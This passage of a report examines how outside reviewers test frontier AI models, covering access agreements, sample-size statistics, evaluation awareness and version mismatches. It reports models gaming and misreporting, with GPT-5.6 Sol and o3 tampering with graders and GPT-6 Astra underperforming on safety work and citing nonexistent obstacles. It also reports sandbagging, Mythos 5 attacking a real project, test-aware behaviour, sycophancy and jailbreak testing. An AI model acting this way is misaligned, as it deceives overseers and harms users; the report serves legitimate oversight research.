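| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four agreements concern training, but Goodfire's is the most likely to change it directly. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI fix undesired behaviour, so their findings could affect a model before its training ends. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

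Because Goodfire will help to correct training runs, someone else should judge whether the corrections worked.

Transluce, a non-profit research group, will assess the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If those tests miss a fault, OpenAI may not know it needs to train the model differently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team.

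Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce controls its report, except for redactions and the ban on publishing results from internal-only models. An OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will receive the complete version. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also look at how test results inform decisions to release a model.

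METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It will have access to checkpoints, records of what the model did during training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months inside OpenAI. Its access includes relevant code and datasets, the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs, and intermediate checkpoints it can query. Apollo could use these to see whether training had rewarded a model for evading its controls, which would be very hard to establish from the finished model.

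Apollo plans two reports, including one on training incentives. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics say these agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve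 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

These restrictions matter because an outsider may not know which training run or document to ask for. An employee worried about a run outside the agreed scope could tell the assessors about it, but might not want to in front of the employer. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Korbak accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

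Mother Jones adds that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so its judgement calls for some caution, but other critics make similar points. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

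OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

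Ahmad's point has some force, because an assessor can find a fault in one training run without reading every message at OpenAI. But the critics are right about the promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Apollo has complained about its own. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. A clean result from such a small sample would provide little reassurance about the rest of OpenAI's training.

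Apollo could at least make that complaint publicly. The terms of an agreement were confidential under the contract excerpts that OpenAI had published a year earlier. Describing restrictions doesn't give assessors the missing evidence, but it helps readers avoid mistaking a limited review for a complete one.

A developer may influence a report without using any formal power to block it, even when reviewers have publication rights. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings in the Hugging Face report and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been cut beyond OpenAI's redactions. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing the report.

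### What obliges a developer to allow a review

Government testing in the United States and Britain began with voluntary agreements, and OpenAI still described its agreements with the two governments' institutes as voluntary in September 2025. Access under these agreements led to repairs to classifiers and products that year, but a company can decline the next review.

Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of US government access to covered models, considerably longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1. Thirty days could be enough to find and confirm a fault, but probably not to retrain a frontier model, repeat its safety tests and have the same officials check the result. Access alone also does not give officials the power to order changes, so they may still have to persuade the developer to fix any fault they find.

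President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments, on 29 September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but it doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

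OpenAI has cited the Accord as a reason for its embedded assessments, according to ITPro. The Accord may therefore lead to more reviews, even though a company could comply by hiring an auditor and then rejecting the auditor's advice.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must explain how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outsiders were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire outside assessors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under this law and as its public summary under the European code.

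SB 53 doesn't generally require a developer to act on an outsider's finding. But if a company promises in its framework to fix a certain kind of fault before launch, ignoring such a fault could break the law. The company decides what to promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes stronger demands. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't define this precisely.

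It also comes closest to requiring companies to act on what reviewers find. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable, and to reduce the risks if they aren't, so a bad enough finding could force a company to act. But the company makes the initial judgement and can choose the remedy. It might add a classifier, restrict access or delay the launch instead of changing the model's weights.

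None of these arrangements is known to require a developer to retrain a model because of a particular outside finding. This is reasonable because retraining may be the wrong remedy, as when a faulty product setting lets material bypass moderation. A rule could instead require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing, explain what it changed or why it didn't, and let the reviewer test the result. OpenAI did something similar when it published its reasons for refusing some of the gpt-oss recommendations.

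### When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic refused to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, which shows that little obliges a developer to give a particular reviewer access. The two had worked together since at least 2024, when the institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute had also just discovered that Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

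UK AISI was well placed to check whether the new model behaved better because its staff knew the tasks, had the records and could have repeated the tests under tighter controls. Anthropic relied on its own tests and on other reviewers, including METR, but neither replaced a retest by the institute that had found the fault.

There was also a case for delay, mainly for hacking tests with internet access. Both organisations were still tightening their controls after the summer's incidents, and repeating the same exercise too soon could have put more outsiders at risk. UK AISI could have tried to get past the model's refusals, or run simpler tests on an isolated network, with much less danger.

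The arrangement was voluntary, so UK AISI could not require access. Executive Order 14409 concerns access for the American government, and the White House Accord came four weeks after the launch. SB 53 requires disclosure about outside evaluators but doesn't give them a right to test. The European code lets a company choose its evaluators, so Anthropic could use METR or another qualified group instead of UK AISI.

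After the launch, UK AISI could still test the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, but the model's classifiers would have intercepted the institute's hacking requests. The institute could have measured how well these safeguards protected the product, but it would have struggled to learn how the weights behaved without them.

UK AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but the decision to allow it was again Anthropic's.

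## What a clean test result shows about behaviour in use

Suppose a reviewer sends a model 3,000 harmful requests before launch, and the model refuses them all. The developer might conclude that the model will hardly ever comply with such requests from the public. Even if nobody changes the model after the test, that conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The reviewer ran enough tests to catch a rare failure.
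2. The tests resemble the way people will use the model.
3. The reviewer drew out what the model can do.
4. The model behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

Drawing out what the model can do matters most when a reviewer is measuring a dangerous ability such as hacking, because a low score is then reassuring. The 3,000 refusals would look the same if any of these assumptions were false, so the reviewer needs separate evidence for each.

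### How many tests are enough

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate if it would produce a result like this less than 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean tests rule out rates above about 0.1%. For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

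| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero, but the reviewer would need more tests to show it.

Comparing two versions of a model also takes a lot of testing. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a reviewer needs about 2,300 prompts for each version. The usual approximation is:

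n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen risks of error. Distinguishing a 0.2% failure rate from a 0.1% rate would take about 23,500 prompts per version. With only 200 prompts per version, a model that fails 1% of the time would record at least as many failures as one that fails 2% of the time in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

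Published results can be hard to interpret because differences between models may be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking tests in which UK AISI ran five models 475 times each and counted how often they broke the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, and chance could easily explain the difference between its rate and GPT-5.4's, so OpenAI couldn't use those two figures to show that it had reduced cheating.

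The calculation also holds only if the reviewer notices every failure. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. If a grader misses half of a model's failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the figure in the table. Developers can miss failures too, as Anthropic did in its first search for hacking incidents.

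A set of 3,000 prompts may contain fewer than 3,000 independent tests. For example, a language model may have written ten variants of each of 300 requests. If the model being tested always treats the ten variants alike, the reviewer has in effect run 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1%.

Outside reviewers often have too little time for large tests. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra to fit an agreed five business days but got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

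### Why red-team prompts are not a sample of use

Even with enough independent tests, these limits apply only to conversations that resemble the test prompts. A pollster can estimate how the whole electorate will vote by picking voters at random, but red teamers choose the prompts they think are most likely to make the model fail. The failure rate they find can therefore be much higher or much lower than the rate in use.

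A model's failure rate in red-team testing will be higher than its failure rate in use if serious attacks are rare. Suppose a model fails on 5% of a red team's prompts, and 100 of its million daily conversations are attacks of the same quality. It would fail on about five of those attacks a day. Applying the 5% rate to all conversations would give 50,000 failures.

The red team's failure rate will be too low if people make kinds of requests the red team never tried. Suppose another 1,000 people a day each make one harmful request in a language missing from the test, and the model complies with half of these requests. That adds 500 failures a day that the test would not detect, even if the model passed every prompt in it.

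Attackers can also keep rewording a request. If each new wording has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who tries 700 of them has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developer doesn't ban the account first.

A developer can get closer to a random sample by testing the model on real conversations from its products. Outsiders can rarely do this because those conversations are private. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which has unusually broad access, can't see customer data. Past conversations also can't represent uses that begin only after a more capable model comes out.

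The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. Single questions can miss faults that appear in longer conversations, as Anthropic's tests on self-harm showed. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a post in which the company warned that results can also change when a tester turns multiple-choice questions into open ones or reorders the answer options. A developer could therefore get a low failure rate by choosing a favourable format, without training the model differently.

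Agents are even harder to test because their behaviour depends on the tools, files and other agents around them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results are very informative about settings researchers haven't tested.

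More realistic tests can be more dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 could reach real people in July 2026 because UK AISI had given its agents the internet access a real attacker would have. The tighter controls described in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) were necessary, but an agent that can't freely use the internet may do worse in the test than it would for a real attacker.

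### Whether the testers drew out what the model can do

A model that completes a difficult hacking task has the ability to do it, but a model may fail because the tester used poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early.

UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI described the results as the minimum the models can do, because it had seen behaviour suggesting they could do more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but that is weak evidence that nobody could get it to succeed.

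Anthropic has warned that a model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test, perhaps because doing badly would make deployment more likely or reduce monitoring (Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). OpenAI's researchers noticed a related problem in GPT-6 Astra without setting out to test for sandbagging. When the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist.

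*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a test that gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. A tester who used only the safety version would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third.

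Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. It may have underperformed on tasks it treated as ethically doubtful instead of openly refusing them. The reason makes little difference to a tester who wants to know what the model can do, especially since OpenAI's monitors did not flag the original sessions as misbehaviour. Trying several framings of a task would help, though the tester can't be sure that any of them produces the model's best work.

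### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating creates the opposite problem, because a model can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted such attempts.

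| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of scoring the attempts in which a model cheated has a flaw. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate it. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in that row extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

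METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but much of the evidence for it came from outside METR's own test.

Despite the cheating, METR was somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as seeking power.

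METR acknowledged that the reassurance might not last. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since training can teach a model to conceal them. To find out whether it had, reviewers would have to examine OpenAI's internal systems and how the company trained and monitored the model. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't answer that question, however many tests the evaluator runs.

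### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, even if it doesn't mention its suspicion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this evaluation awareness as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder.

Models' awareness that they are being tested has increased quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put it at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

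These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. A model can also consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic tries to measure awareness that affects what the model does. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each conversation, and a judge scores whether the model's belief that it is in a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 met this standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

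cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The choice in question might be to abandon a harmful plan, or simply to mention that the scenario seems artificial. The 43% therefore doesn't show how much to discount a good result.

A model's answers don't always show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy research group IAPS, reports that in UK AISI tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

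Test awareness also weakens the earlier calculation. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 90% of them. Only 300 results show how it behaves without that suspicion, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises tenfold, to 1%. Those 300 tests may also be unusual, since they are the ones that did not raise the model's suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real open-source project. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models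 from other developers.

They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage, as Mythos 5 did. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

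Researchers have several ways to allow for awareness:

- **More realistic tests.** Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic computer systems. A model may still notice details that the designers overlooked.
- **Editing the reasoning.** Researchers can remove or insert thoughts about being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in their work on scheming, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This affects only suspicions that the model writes down.
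- **Steering.** Researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They then suppress that pattern while the model works and compare its behaviour with normal runs. If it misbehaves more, awareness may have been improving its results, though suppressing the pattern could also disrupt something else.
- **Other evidence.** Anthropic says it intends to keep several lines of argument in parallel, so that its safety case doesn't depend entirely on tests a model might recognise.

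Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which most outside testers don't have. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

Experts disagree about how much testing can still achieve. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is watching. Mallen was more optimistic about one important fault, saying there was now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task.

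Both could be right, since Mallen was describing current models and Selsam was describing a trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### Who checks the repairs

A test that finds a fault should lead to a fix and then another test. The developer usually runs the second test itself. This is quick and avoids sharing secrets, but it leaves the people who made the fix to judge whether it worked.

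CNA reported that, after a pilot review inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. The fixes may all be sound, but the only public evidence for them is OpenAI's own statement.

Checking that a fix worked can take much more work than finding the fault. One successful attack can reveal a weakness, but showing that a failure rate has fallen from 2% to 1% takes about 4,600 answers from the two versions of the model combined. At five minutes per answer, grading them would take a specialist almost ten weeks of full-time work. Automated grading is faster, but somebody has to check a sample of the grades.

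The reviewer who found the fault knows best how to reproduce it, but may share the developer's blind spots after months of working together. A second reviewer could try different attacks. A serious fault would justify using both reviewers.

The reason for a good test result can remain uncertain even after both the tester and the developer investigate, as happened with UK AISI's Mythos 5 incident. On 23 October 2026, the institute and Anthropic published separate studies of the incident, Anthropic's under the title *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.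 Improved training should also benefit people using the newer models, but if the models behaved better because they recognised the evaluation, much of the improvement could disappear outside it.

Reviewers could check more fixes if they came back regularly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. On a second visit, a reviewer could test the fixes prompted by the first, including any that the developer finished only after a launch.

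### What a review can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure exists, even if the prompt was unusual and the model handled many others well. When UK AISI's red team gets past a safeguard, the developer can't dismiss the result because the sample is too small. The developer can reasonably ask how often the failure would happen in use, but a single case isn't enough to estimate that.

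With enough prompts, a reviewer can also show that a known failure has become rarer on a given test. If the model fails on 100 of 5,000 new attacks before a repair and on 50 of them afterwards, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer can then say that the repaired model resists those kinds of attack better. How much safer the model is for the public depends on how often real attackers use those kinds of attack.

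A review can also establish that a developer's claim lacks support, sometimes without any new tests of the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues in detail that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict with what people intended. It claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

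In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

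METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the argument for it. The distinction matters for later models. If the risk is low because a model can't do enough damage, a more capable successor could be dangerous even if it passes the same tests. The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

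METR has reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's claims about AI systems that automate research. For the February 2026 edition, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more non-public data for the August edition. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. The review also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

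Reviewers can check a developer's claims only if the developer states them clearly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies generally don't make structured, standardised safety claims, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

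## Whether the model tested is the model people use

Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, and many update it after launch without changing its name. A reviewer's findings may therefore describe a version that the public never used, or one that is no longer available.

Two versions of a model can be the same at three levels. They have the same weights if every number that training produced is identical. They are the same system if the weights and everything around them match, including the system prompt, classifiers, tools, and the routing that decides which model answers a request. They behave the same way if they give the same kinds of answers to the same requests equally often.

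A review of one model may apply only partly to another with the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, so a measurement of what those weights can do without safeguards applies to both. But Mythos has looser safeguards, so readers can learn very little about it from a count of the hacking requests Fable blocks. Ticong reported in September 2026 that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a British reviewer with an ordinary account couldn't check the difference.

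Versions with different weights can also behave almost identically. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The original scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and the copy scored 77.8%. But quantizing the smaller 8B model cut its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%, so similar behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on another.

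Some mismatches are deliberate, as when reviewers test a helpful-only model.

### Training that continues after the test

OpenAI's o3-mini is a mild example of a mismatch between the tested and released models. Red teamers attacked a "near-final" checkpoint, and from 4 January 2025 Gray Swan let people try to jailbreak it in an online contest. OpenAI then post-trained the model further and launched it on 31 January. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) judged that the risk recommendations based on the red teaming still applied. That is plausible after small changes, but the contest's 3.6% attack success rate is for a checkpoint that OpenAI never launched.

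OpenAI gave the outside assessors of o3 and o4-mini both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but some assessors may not have tested both. According to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints, and UK AISI tested an early version of the safeguards. Red teamers who looked for unsafe answers about images used several checkpoints, but OpenAI combined their results, so readers can't see whether the later checkpoints were safer.

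METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring of one programming task in 5 of 24 attempts. That result can't show whether OpenAI reduced the fault before launch or accidentally made it worse. Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 had the same limitation. But testing only the launch candidate would also have drawbacks. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and testing during development may be important.

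Five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would later change. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

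OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was more than two weeks. This fits METR's 15 days and doesn't contradict the newspaper's report, because other testers may have had much less time. The length of access also varied between models. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release.

The claim that the checkpoints were nearly identical is harder to assess. OpenAI could support it by running the same tests on the checkpoint and the released model and publishing both sets of results. Without those results, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement about which changes are small.

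### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

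Changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the existing rewards give a frank answer two points more than a flattering one. One change that adds a point to the flattering answer still leaves the frank answer ahead. Three such changes put the flattering answer ahead by one point, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up ratings, the kind of feedback that had probably helped make the model flattering. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

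OpenAI mentions no outside testers in its account of the update. The company used external red teamers for frontier models and for products that brought new risks, and it doesn't describe this update as either. Outside testers had no chance to find the flattery, though they might also have missed it.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within five days, people using "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, the flattering model, and the flattering model with new instructions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had evaluated the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

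Other changes attract less attention. In one OpenAI test, a system message forbids the model to say a certain phrase, and a message from the business using the model is designed to trick it into saying the phrase. o1 scored 70% on this test in the o3-mini card of January 2025 and 89% in the o3 card of April. OpenAI says in the April card that it compares against the latest versions of live models. The test may also have changed, but a reader relying on the January figure would have had an outdated picture of o1.

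### What customers can change

A business that builds on a model usually adds its own instructions, so its users get a different system from the one reviewers tested. OpenAI recognised that these instructions could be used to get around a model's safeguards, and trained o3 and o4-mini to prioritise OpenAI's system messages over them. In tests where the two conflicted, o3 followed the system message 86% of the time and o4-mini 68%.

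Some developers also let customers fine-tune a copy of a model, which changes its weights and can affect its behavior well beyond the subject of the new training. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code. After only 42 training steps, the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for their statistical test to detect the difference more than half of the time. They didn't measure safety, but a customer who fine-tunes a model for coding can't assume that it will still refuse the same requests.

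Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the developer's platform can stay in place. A review of the original weights may therefore no longer apply to a customer's fine-tuned copy, even though a review of the platform's classifiers still does.

### Version names and hashes

A model's name is the natural first place to check its version. OpenAI offers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that are meant to identify fixed versions. Some of its interfaces have also returned a "system fingerprint", a code identifying the configuration used to answer the request.

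Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from March to May 2026, sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. A code may also change with the hardware or serving software, so this variation doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the weights, and a reviewer can't use the codes to tell whether a model is still the one they tested. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

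A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight in a model's weights file produces a different string. A reviewer could record the hash of the checkpoint they test and compare it with the hash of the released model. The developer can publish both hashes without revealing the weights.

If the hashes of two model files match, the files contain the same weights. The match doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running that file, and it doesn't cover the system prompt or classifiers unless the developer hashes those too. Comparing hashes is also too strict for some purposes, because a quantized copy that behaves almost identically will have a different hash.

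### Comparing answers

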